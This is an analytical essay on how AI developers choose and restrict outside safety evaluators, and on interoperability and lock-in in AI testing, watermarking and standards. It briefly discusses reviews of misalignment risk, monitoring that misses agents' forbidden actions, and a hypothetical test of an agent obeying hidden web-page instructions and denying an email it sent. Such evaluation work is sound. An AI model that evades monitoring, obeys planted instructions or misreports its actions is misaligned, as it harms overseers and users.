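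Abdu and Jacobs see the same turnover as part of the problem, because new tests keep appearing without agreement on which ones matter, and companies can pick those that suit them. A company whose model is no better than its rival's should still win about five of ten benchmarks, and it can report only those five. Turnover therefore protects against a company that owns one benchmark but makes selective reporting easier. A buyer could prevent this by naming the tests before seeing any results.

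The owner of a standard usually also writes its new versions. AIUC, for example, updates its standard every quarter, each time deciding what a safe agent has to do. Outsiders could check these updates for influence by comparing each version with the last and asking which certified companies would have failed under the old one.

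## How AI developers choose, pay and restrict their outside evaluators

Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI kept Epoch from disclosing that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Such terms matter even more when an evaluator examines how an AI company manages its risks. Outsiders can't repeat that work, so they depend on what the evaluator is allowed to see and publish.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised that the company would accept embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Amodei also wanted outside evaluators to be free to publish their main conclusions "without editorial control". Within days OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). No agreed standards or legislation govern such reviews, so each company picks its own evaluators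 and negotiates terms with them.

### An evaluator that is also a customer

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, on 18 September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead a team that attacks models to find their weaknesses, tests their safeguards and assesses their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. The team can observe models during training, follow Anthropic's decisions about how to build and release them, and talk to employees. It can also check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.

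Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. The announcement doesn't say how much of that money Accenture will earn by evaluating Anthropic.

Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet. If the Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors is a guide, a pool would solve only part of the problem, because Anthropic could still choose Accenture and have the pool pay.

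Accenture does a lot of other business with Anthropic. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group to help other companies adopt Claude. Anthropic said at the time that about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on its models and that tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would get Claude Code.

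Accenture uses Claude heavily, so it has good reason to find serious faults early, but it also sells services built on Claude and could lose business if those faults became public. Suppose Faculty found that Anthropic's monitoring missed a tenth of an agent's forbidden actions. Faculty would probably tell Anthropic at once, but Accenture's consultants might prefer milder wording in the public report if they were about to sell a client a Claude project. The conflict is more likely to affect what Accenture publishes than what it tells Anthropic privately. There is no public evidence that Accenture has softened a finding.

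Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should have expertise, hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic wrote the criterion on dependence and also decides who meets it. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic for its income. It is less clear whether Accenture depends on Anthropic operationally, because its developers could switch to another programming tool but would need time to do so.

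### The other evaluators

Anthropic's 15 October update also named METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. The company was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has company equipment, a workspace, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

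Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is, because a bank examiner works for a regulator and the bank can't dismiss them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff for the job.

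METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens (the units companies use to meter model use). It uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so if a developer revoked its access, its other work could suffer too. Anthropic's rule against operational dependence might exclude METR as well as Accenture if it were applied strictly.

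Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees, and Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to stand aside. The comparison is fair, but accounting is a very large profession, while few people know how to evaluate the most advanced models, and many of them have met at work. A rule that excluded everyone with such ties would leave evaluation to independent people who would miss problems.

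OpenAI announced in November that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors. In a critical blog post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. It is unclear whether Anthropic still owns the stake or has any control over Goodfire.

A competitor's stake could make an evaluator too harsh, since Anthropic might gain customers if OpenAI received a bad report. It could also make OpenAI worry about protecting its secrets. But Goodfire had announced Anthropic's investment, so OpenAI presumably knew about it and considered the risk acceptable.

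### What the White House accord leaves open

On 29 September the White House released an accord with some of the largest AI companies. As Desai describes it, developers should watch for risks, set up their own controls, and have outside auditors or evaluators check that they work. Internal teams should deal with the risks the assessors identify, and an independent committee of the company's board should oversee the findings and the response.

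The accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore keep its promise by hiring its largest customer to read its written procedures for two weeks, or by letting a non-profit question its staff and attack its models for six months.

The phrase "auditors or evaluators" covers both an audit of a company's procedures and a test of its models, so a developer can choose whichever is less likely to embarrass it.

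The board committee is a useful addition because managers can't simply ignore a finding they dislike. But its members serve the company, and a company preparing to sell shares has a strong reason to keep bad news quiet. The committee also can't correct for an assessment that never covered the main risk.

Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, and outside checks on the quality of their work. Such rules would suit Desai's own firm and might exclude a capable but unaccredited research group. Desai also accepts that assessments shouldn't be too expensive for smaller developers. In Salop and Scheffman's model, large companies could profit from costs that high.

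### The dispute over publication

Anthropic and OpenAI promised independence in public, but two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that findings would reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff would take secrets to competitors. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. All the sources are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how far either company pressed its demands.

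Developers reasonably worry about leaks, since a better training method can be worth a fortune and is easy to remember. Evaluators can reduce this risk without giving developers control over their conclusions. METR (2026) says it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

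Observers would be a precaution with a serious drawback, because an engineer might not admit that a safety test had been rushed if a colleague from management were listening.

The drawbacks of a ban on working at two companies would depend on whom it covered. If it covered individuals, an organisation that placed six people at each of four developers would need 24 people instead of rotating the same six. If it covered whole organisations, it could rule out comparisons like METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. It would also tie each organisation to a single developer, leaving it badly placed to criticise that developer.

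Reuters found that the talks were changing quickly. Two days after Reuters published its article, Anthropic announced that METR could publish its results. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in each category. The new terms were a real concession, because Anthropic had a full veto over an earlier METR review that was still awaiting publication. It is unknown whether the Reuters article influenced Anthropic's decision.

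### METR's critical reviews

That earlier review appeared on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

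METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic removed nothing from METR's review, and METR changed no conclusions in response to the company's comments.

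METR had been critical before. In a review of Anthropic's February report on the risk that AI could automate research and development, METR (2026) concluded in May that the evidence did not adequately support the company's case. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people used its models, and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and wrote a second review to cover the changes.

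Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than before. A company that wanted a lenient evaluator would probably not have done so. METR's record is the best evidence so far against the view that evaluators chosen by developers will approve whatever they see.

However, in Lerner and Tirole's model, a seller whom buyers doubt does better with a strict certifier, so Anthropic may benefit from METR's reputation for criticism. The public would benefit too, but this incentive protects only evaluators with strong reputations. Newspapers would report it if Anthropic dropped METR after a harsh review, but hardly anyone would notice if a small evaluation company lost its contract.

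In May, October and November, METR also agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low. METR may well have been right each time, but nobody has yet seen what Anthropic does when an evaluator concludes that the risk is high. A company's veto over publication makes the record harder to interpret, because readers see only the reviews that the company let through.

### More access, fewer published details

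On 5 November METR published two documents based on its new access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold, which is a more serious disagreement than a complaint about a survey.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

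Anthropic removed nothing while it had a veto and a great deal after giving it up. The difference may reflect what the reviewers had seen rather than greater secrecy. The October review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal risk report, while the November team had seen far more that competitors would want. METR also said in the Frontier Risk Report that, with a few stated exceptions, the participating companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

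The subject probably mattered too. If a new technique doubles the speed of research, a description of it is strong evidence of risk but also helps competitors. Someone familiar with past dealings with the companies had told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Epoch had no such right when OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, so readers couldn't know that something was missing.

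Even so, METR noted that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't weigh those interpretations themselves, so they have to trust the judgement of a few people who know the company well. A second evaluator with the same access could check whether each deletion was necessary. Anthropic could also agree to release the removed passages after a year or two, when most of the secrets would have lost their value.

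### AEF-1, the evaluators' own rules

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations, including METR. In an open letter on embedded evaluation, it called on AI companies to use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Its rules for independence are in AEF-1, which sets out minimum conditions for outside evaluations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) questioned whether the forum's members were independent at all. People involved in the project then pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, and Bak-Coleman responded to it in a second blog post.

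| Clause of AEF-1 | What it covers | Gap according to Bak-Coleman |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The tested company must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances | A competitor of the tested company may control them |
| 2.4 | The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation | The checklist has no question that would catch shares held by a sister or father |
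| 2.4(3) | The evaluator must disclose stakes held by a competitor | Disclosure doesn't prevent the competitor from having control |
| 2.4(5) | The evaluator must state whether its staff on the evaluation also work for the tested company or a direct competitor | The question leaves out recent jobs, past consulting and job offers |

The gap in clause 2.4(5) has already mattered. During METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, because the evaluator didn't work there yet. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required.

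Bak-Coleman gives two more examples. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its safety document for GPT-4o later co-wrote an outside evaluation that covered the model. Another person left OpenAI for METR and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention that person's earlier job. Neither example shows that anyone changed a result.

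Clause 2.4 of AEF-1 already requires evaluators to disclose all relevant conflicts, including a recent job, but the evaluator decides what counts as relevant. A checklist is useful mainly because it takes that decision away from the person with the conflict.

Medical and scientific publishing solved much of this problem long ago. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 could easily add a similar period and a question about talks over future jobs. Two American heart associations let experts with ties to an affected company join the discussion but not vote on the relevant recommendations. Evaluators could similarly let a former OpenAI engineer explain how its systems work, while colleagues without such ties decide how risky they are. This would keep expertise that a complete ban would exclude.

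### Donors and future access

Many of the forum's members receive money from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible and has spent heavily on AI risk. According to Bak-Coleman, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund the evaluators. AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose these donors' stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with oil companies and an environmental charity.

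A donor's conflict of interest could be large. If a donor owned 1% of an AI company worth $1 trillion, a bad report that lowered the company's value by half a per cent would cost the donor $50 million, which could easily be more than the donor gives to the evaluator. This would affect the evaluator's work only if the donor cared about the loss and the evaluator knew about it and was willing to please the donor. Such influence is less direct than a fee from the tested company.

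The oil comparison also fails in one respect. Many of these donors fund evaluators because they think AI could be catastrophic, so their money could just as well encourage evaluators to exaggerate the danger. Bak-Coleman, who calls predictions that AI will destroy humanity "crank claims", might find that bias just as worrying. Either bias is a reason to disclose donors' interests. Disclosure would take almost no effort, and METR's own policy already includes the test of whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment less after reading the full details of a possible conflict.

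Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with evaluators' desire for future access. An evaluator who wants to come back next year has a reason to soften its criticism now, even if nobody mentions it, and no disclosure form can remove that reason. METR's record shows that an evaluator can criticise a developer and return, but METR is unusually well known.

A contract could remove most of the pressure by guaranteeing access for, say, three years whatever the evaluator reported, and by requiring the developer to publicly explain any decision to end access early. But the pressure would return as renewal approached. Having a lottery or an outside authority choose the evaluators would work better (a later section covers licensing and pooled funds).

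Bak-Coleman's claim that these evaluations are "clearly captured" goes beyond the evidence. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires a shift away from the public interest, and Bak-Coleman documents relationships but no changed results. METR's critical reviews also count against the claim. The blog posts do show that the present rules would often not reveal capture if it occurred.

### Could the first arrangements become the standard?

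An evaluator that knows a company's internal systems has an advantage over a newcomer. Anthropic's two 2026 risk reports came out six months apart, in February and August. If a new evaluator needs four months to learn the company's tools and find out whom to ask, it has only two months left for the review. The existing evaluator has all six and will usually produce a better report, even if the newcomer is just as skilled. Anthropic's staff would also have to teach the newcomer, which gives the company another reason to keep its existing evaluator.

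Training could strengthen this advantage. Accenture and Anthropic together expect to spend at least $2 billion over five years, and much of the money may go to people who learn the work on Anthropic's models. If a government later required evaluators to have experience inside a leading AI company, Faculty and METR could qualify, but most university laboratories could not. The rule would look neutral and might be sensible, but the evaluators who qualified would be those the developers had chosen years earlier.

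Report formats are easier to copy. METR begins its recent reviews by summarising what the company could remove and whether the removals affected METR's conclusions. Any other evaluator can do the same for free, and the public would benefit if all of them did. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has complained that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, so some standardisation would be welcome.

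The AEF-1 checklist would be worse to adopt into law unchanged. If a law accepted it as proof of independence, an evaluator negotiating for a job at the tested company could truthfully answer "No" and qualify as independent. The forum can change its voluntary checklist at a meeting, but amending the law may take years.

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to publish its own proposal by 15 December 2026 on what governments could do for embedded evaluators, covering who pays them, what they may see and how they stay independent. The White House accord left much of this open, so the first finished draft could have a lot of influence, as Shrishak observed of European standard-setting. The proposal could still be good, since Anthropic has already said it shouldn't pay its evaluators directly. Governments could compare it with the evaluators' open letter and ask critics such as Bak-Coleman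 for a third version.

So far, the arrangements are too varied and unstable to count as lock-in. The evaluators include a large consulting firm, non-profits and a start-up, and OpenAI has chosen at least one that Anthropic has not. Anthropic's publication terms changed within weeks, and the company says many details of embedded evaluation are still undecided.

A change of evaluator would provide better evidence of how hard it is to switch. If a developer replaced METR or Faculty and the new team published a comparable review within a few months, switching would be fairly easy. If the new team needed a year, or if developers kept the same evaluators because nobody else could do the work in time, the choices made in autumn 2026 would already be hard to reverse.

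## Do interoperability requirements and reference implementations prevent lock-in?

When an AI developer replaces its evaluator, it loses people who know its systems. The old evaluator's test pages, logs and scores may also work only in that evaluator's software, so the new evaluator has to start again. An interoperability requirement addresses this by making vendors' tools work together or exchange results, which makes a product easier to leave. A reference implementation is working software, published with a standard, that shows how to carry the standard out. It can work against an interoperability requirement by leading everyone to use the same product.

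### What would have to be exchangeable

A rule that AI testing tools must be "interoperable" means little until someone lists what has to move between them. For the hypothetical test of a screening agent against instructions hidden in web pages, that list would have five items.

| What has to move | In the test for hidden instructions | What happens if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | The web pages, the planted instructions and the simulated mailbox | A new laboratory writes its own attacks, so old and new scores measure different things |
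| Model access | A standard way to start the agent, give it tools and reset it | Every agent needs a new adapter, and a poor adapter lowers its score |
| Logs | Every page the agent read and every action it took | Nobody can recheck an old result |
| Scoring rules | Exact rules, such as whether an unsent draft counts as obeying | Two harnesses score the same behaviour differently |
| Result format | The score with the agent's version, settings, number of tries and margin of error | Readers can't tell whether two scores are comparable |

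Logs and scoring rules probably matter most for lock-in. If a regulator has complete logs from harness A and harness B can read them, the regulator can rescore the old runs under B's rules and keep its history when it switches. It doesn't have to run the agents again, which matters because some of them will no longer exist. In the earlier example of 100 firms, this portability turned a lone switcher's loss of 8.9 into a gain of 1.

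If a log records only the conversation, rescoring it won't reveal that the agent sent an email it denied sending, even if the log is in the standard format. Rescoring old logs also can't show how an agent would have handled an attack that harness A didn't include.

Laboratories would therefore need to run both harnesses side by side for a while. Suppose 20 agents are tested in both, and B's scores are three points lower on average. If the gap is close to three points for every agent, a simple correction works. But if it ranges from zero to nine points, some agents near the pass mark will pass in one harness and fail in the other, whatever file format the harnesses use.

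Test items are the hardest part to share, because developers could train their agents on published attacks. But a test's owner could use secrecy as an excuse to keep rivals out. A reasonable compromise would be to publish retired attacks and give current ones to every accredited laboratory on the same confidential terms.

### What happened when UK banks had to share an interface

In banking, a regulator forced an interface on companies whose customers rarely left. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that the large, established banks didn't have to compete hard enough for customers. Only about 3% of people moved their current account in a year. A customer's own bank could also see years of transactions that a rival lender couldn't, so the rival had to guess how risky the customer was.

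In 2017 the authority ordered the nine largest banks to build a common interface. Customers could use it to let other companies read their account data or start payments for them. The system, called Open Banking, began operating in January 2018.

The authority had a new body write a single specification for all the banks. The body also kept a directory of the companies allowed to connect and supplied software that checked whether a bank's interface followed the specification. The nine banks had to fund this body but did not control it. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, ran separate tests of the security layer. The new body also wrote guidelines on what customers should see when they gave permission, because a bank could follow the specification and still put people off with confusing screens.

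The banks paid for the central body and rebuilt their own systems, which together cost at least hundreds of millions of pounds. Several banks missed the first deadline, and the authority did not declare the work complete until 2024. In 2021 an outside investigation found serious failings in how the central body was run, even though it was independent of the banks it regulated, and its head resigned.

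By mid-2025 Open Banking had about 15 million active users in the UK. Many of them used budgeting apps or accounting software, or paid tax bills straight from their bank accounts. Economists led by Tania Babina found in UK data that consumers had used the system to get financial advice and credit, and that small businesses had used it to borrow from new lenders. Their model also predicts that people who would rather not share their data may pay more for credit, since lenders may suspect they have something to hide.

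The reform did not lead many people to change banks. Most users kept their old account and added a service from another company. That is still a gain, and the same might happen with AI tests. A laboratory could keep harness A and run a rival's scoring on the same logs, which would show whether A was making mistakes.

Open Banking is good evidence that a mandated interface can help new suppliers, but it can't show how large the effect was, because digital banks and smartphones were spreading at the same time. The UK also had a regulator with legal power over nine easily identified banks, and AI testing has no equivalent yet.

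### Marks that anyone can read

The closest AI has come to an interoperability mandate is a rule on marking generated content. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose AI systems produce images, sound, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. Their marking methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as this is technically feasible.

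The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts, generally asks for two layers of marking on images, audio and video. One is signed metadata, a record attached to the file that states where the content came from. The other is a watermark, a hidden signal in the content itself. According to the Commission, a company that doesn't sign must convince national authorities that its own measures are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them.

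The code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says only one technology fits the code's description. This is the standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera or AI system writes a record of how it made the file and signs the record with a digital certificate. If anyone changes the file or the record, the signature no longer matches. The specification is public and free software for it exists, so a newspaper can read the record without asking the company that made the image.

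Anyone can sign a false statement, so being able to read a record isn't enough reason to trust it. C2PA therefore keeps a trust list of approved certificate authorities. Websites have used the same kind of system for decades (C2PA, 2025). Any certificate authority that meets C2PA's published policy can be on the list, but it may issue trusted certificates only for products that have passed C2PA's conformance programme.

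According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, applicants sign a legal agreement, submit diagrams and documents, and answer questions from the programme's staff. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) reports that the initial phase relied on applicants' own declarations because audits were complicated and the organisers wanted to start quickly.

C2PA's members could therefore still influence who counts as trustworthy, even though the format is open. A Google employee co-chaired the task force that built the programme, and Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach its highest level, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. A company that helped write the requirements would naturally be ready early, so this is not evidence of favouritism, but a small competitor doesn't get that head start.

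On 1 January 2026 C2PA froze an older, interim trust list. Files signed while their certificates were valid will still count under the older trust model, but certificate holders will need to join the programme to remain trusted once their old certificates expire. Grove, in *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, worries that the cost of meeting these requirements could shut out small teams. Grove runs SSL.com, which sells certificates and now gives away basic ones that last a year. The offer removes part of the cost, but it also makes the recipients obvious customers for the company's paid service.

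Apache could read the Java specification but couldn't accept the licence terms for its tests. C2PA's legal agreement could cause the same problem if it ever limited what people may do with a product that passes.

### Marks that need the owner's detector

Metadata disappears easily, for instance when someone takes a screenshot. A watermark usually survives because it is part of the picture or sound, but people can't see or hear it, and only software with the matching detector can find it.

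Google's watermark, SynthID, is the most important example. Google opened its detector to the public in early October 2026, after more than a year of limited testing. The detector recognises SynthID marks in media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Apple will follow, according to Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. A file that tests negative may still have been made with AI from a company that doesn't use SynthID.

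The detector's terms set daily limits and ban bulk checks by software, which makes Google's accuracy claims hard to verify. In a 2025 paper, Google's researchers reported that a version of SynthID for partners detected 99.72% of marked images after various kinds of damage and wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked ones. At that rate, an independent researcher who tested 10,000 unmarked photos would expect only ten false alarms, give or take three, so even a test that large would give only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. Uploading that many photos by hand is impractical. The EU code requires free and unlimited access for independent researchers, journalists and regulators, so Google has to give them another way to run checks.

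Google has a good reason to limit queries to its detector, because a forger with unlimited queries can keep editing a picture until the mark disappears. But a company can publish its method while keeping secret the key that distinguishes its mark from those of other companies. Google has published the code for SynthID's text version.

*Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) describes work with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI on "interoperable watermarking tools using SynthID". These tools work together because they all use Google's technology, and users benefit from being able to check several companies' output in one place. In Open Banking, by contrast, competitors could build their own products around a shared interface.

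Partners may find SynthID hard to leave. Suppose an AI company has marked a billion images with SynthID and wants to switch to a rival watermark. The code lets it retire a detector only if the replacement can still detect the old marks. The company would need Google's continued help, or a detector it could run itself, for as long as people wanted to check those images. A partner could protect itself by securing a written right to one or the other before it marks any images.

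### What changes in February 2027

Companies that sign the code must make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027. They can offer a standard access method through which other software sends files to the right detector, put a publicly readable "signpost" in the content to identify the detector, or run a shared detector with other signatories, as long as any signatory may join. They can also use another solution that works comparably well.

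A signpost would help fact-checkers most, because it would tell them which detector to use. As IPTC notes, they now have to check each company's system in turn. This takes time and increases the risk of error. If 50 detectors each wrongly flag 0.1% of genuine photos, and their errors are independent, a genuine photo has a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or nearly 5%, chance of being flagged by at least one. In a batch of 10,000 genuine photos, almost 500 would be wrongly flagged, compared with ten for a single detector. The signpost would, however, need protection against forgery.

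These options do much less for an AI company that is choosing or leaving a watermark. None requires a watermark's owner to let a competitor build a detector for it. The consortium option could strengthen the leading watermark if most companies decided that joining Google's system was the easiest way to comply. To limit this, the code requires a shared detector to work with other detection systems. It also encourages any company that publishes a detection specification to supply a reference implementation.

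It is too early to say whether the requirement to connect different watermarks works, because in early December 2026 its deadline is still two months away. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the marking duty applied to new systems from 2 August 2026, but to systems already on the market only from 2 December. In early December, the public SynthID detector covers a small group of companies. After February, researchers could send the same marked files through several companies' tools and count how often the files reach the right detector.

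### Working code as a guide to the text

A reference implementation can prevent differences in test code like those that gave LLaMA two very different scores on the same test. Engineers can see how working code handles a crashed agent or a blank answer and do the same. The code also makes testing cheaper for small companies, and outsiders can inspect it for mistakes.

A reference implementation contains choices that nobody debated. Suppose the code stops an agent after 30 steps because its programmer wanted quick results. If every laboratory copies the code, agents that need more steps fail, and the limit becomes the rule although no committee approved it. A bug can become a rule in the same way, because vendors adjust their products until they pass and then object when someone fixes the bug.

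A product can gain this kind of power without official status. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) gives the example of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips, which became the industry standard for advanced AI work simply because so many people used it. Mueller and Yoo generally favour privately written standards and think good institutions can manage the risk of capture.

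### The database standard with only one database

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, ran into this problem in 2010 with its draft Web SQL Database standard. The draft would have let websites store data on a visitor's computer and search it with SQL, a common database language. The browsers that supported it all used SQLite, a small free database program.

Database programs support slightly different versions of SQL, so the Web SQL standard had to specify one. According to Chrome for Developers' *Deprecating and removing Web SQL*, it required browsers to implement the version supported by SQLite 3.6.19. A browser maker with its own database would have had to copy the behaviour of that SQLite release, including any quirks that websites relied on.

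Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, refused to support the Web SQL Database draft. In the comments on Mozilla's *Beyond HTML5* (2010), Arun Ranganathan wrote that "do what SQLite does" wasn't a good standard, and that changes between SQLite releases could break websites. In November 2010, W3C's *Web SQL Database* (2010) announced that work had stopped because the process needed several independent implementations and every interested browser maker had used SQLite.

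SQLite's owners weren't selling it to browser makers, and they had put the code in the public domain, which is even freer than an open-source licence. That still didn't make SQLite a safe basis for a standard. Sicking (2011), a Mozilla engineer, also objected that SQLite might be unmaintained in ten years and that some companies were unwilling to include other people's code because of the legal risk.

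Many developers were furious. Maynard (2011) complained that Web SQL had died because the world's most widely used database was too good, and called this a "catastrophic failure of the W3C process". The complaint has some force, since a single good program is more useful to a developer than a perfect standard that no browser supports. On the same mailing list, Barstow quoted one participant's conditions for reviving the project. Nobody met these conditions, which included two independent, production-quality databases that supported exactly the same version of SQL at roughly the same speed.

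Browsers instead adopted IndexedDB, a standard that is harder to use but specifies only the requests a website can make and the results it gets back. Firefox built IndexedDB on top of SQLite and Chrome built it on another database, but website code didn't depend on which one a browser used. Chrome kept Web SQL until 2023, then removed it and pointed developers to a version of SQLite that websites can load as an ordinary package, without requiring browser makers to include it.

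W3C was probably right to stop, although the decision inconvenienced developers for years. For AI tests, it would be better to standardise the harness's inputs and outputs and leave the code in between open to competition.

### Two teams and one text

The IETF, the internet standards body whose delays Simcoe studied, requires a specification to have at least two independent, widely used implementations that work together before it can become a full Internet Standard. An earlier version of the rule explicitly applied to every option in the specification, so an option that only one program supported had to be removed.

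The rule works because people who write both the text and the code fill the gaps in the text from memory, while a second team has only the text. If the second team's program can't communicate with the original, either someone made a programming error or the text is unclear. It is much better to find this out before thousands of products depend on the text.

A clause on patents also requires each implementer to have separately obtained a licence if the technology needs one. Under such a rule, Sun would have had to show that an outside project could accept its licence terms before Java could become a standard.

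The IETF applies the rule only at the last stage. Most of its standards stay at an earlier level, "Proposed Standard", which usually doesn't require any implementation, and much of the internet runs on them without obvious trouble. The rule can also miss errors, since two teams can misread a sentence in the same way or build on the same faulty component. It is most valuable where a mistake would be hard to reverse, such as after a law refers to the test.

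### Can a public tool lock users in?

The UK's AI Security Institute released its test harness, Inspect, in May 2024 under the MIT licence, the same open-source licence that Promptfoo uses. The institute develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, which builds evaluation tools. Outside contributors have added features and a large collection of ready-made tests. METR adopted Inspect in place of its own harness, Vivaria. Apollo Research, Epoch AI and some AI companies also use it.

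Inspect already offers much of what an interoperability rule would require. A test has separate parts for the questions, the procedure and the scoring, so a laboratory can replace one and keep the others. The logs record the agent's messages and actions in detail, and users can save them in JSON, a common text format that other programs can read. Users can also rescore old logs with a new scoring method.

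Even so, Inspect could lock users in. As more laboratories use it, people write more tests for it. Those tests are Python programs that call Inspect's own functions. Moving 200 of them to another harness at two days each would take one engineer more than a year and a half. AI coding tools should shorten the work considerably, but someone would still have to check that every test gave the same results as before.

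The danger here is that users might stay with a harness that had fallen behind, or depend on a British government programme whose budget or priorities could change. High prices aren't the danger, because users could always take the free code elsewhere. The licence lets anyone start a separate version, but it doesn't provide the people to maintain one.

When a test uses a language model to grade answers and the user hasn't chosen a grader, Inspect defaults to the model being tested. This is convenient for a quick experiment but would be a poor rule for certification, since models may favour their own output. Any careful evaluator will change the setting, but if a law required only "an evaluation in Inspect", a vendor could keep the default and still comply.

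A shared harness also makes a second evaluation less useful. Suppose two laboratories with different harnesses each miss a certain kind of failure 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it only 1% of the time. If the errors come from a harness they share, both miss it whenever one does. METR's move to Inspect probably prevented a lot of duplicated work, but it also left the field with one fewer independent harness.

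None of this amounts to capture, because the institute doesn't sell AI models or certificates and no law requires Inspect. Inspect is a much safer common tool than one owned by an AI company, as long as no regulation specifies it by name and version, the way the Web SQL draft specified SQLite 3.6.19.

### Conditions for success

An interoperability rule for AI tests should cover logs and scoring as well as the final score. Otherwise, users will be able to export scores that no other laboratory can interpret. The rule also needs conformance tests, because without them a vendor can export a technically valid file that omits much of the useful information.

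The leading vendor shouldn't maintain the interface, because it could add features to suit its next product and leave competitors to catch up after each release. A neutral body with secure funding would be better, preferably one that publishes its decisions and whose leaders can be removed. The UK's approach of putting the heaviest duties on the largest companies also makes sense, because the cost of an elaborate interface might put a small test vendor out of business.

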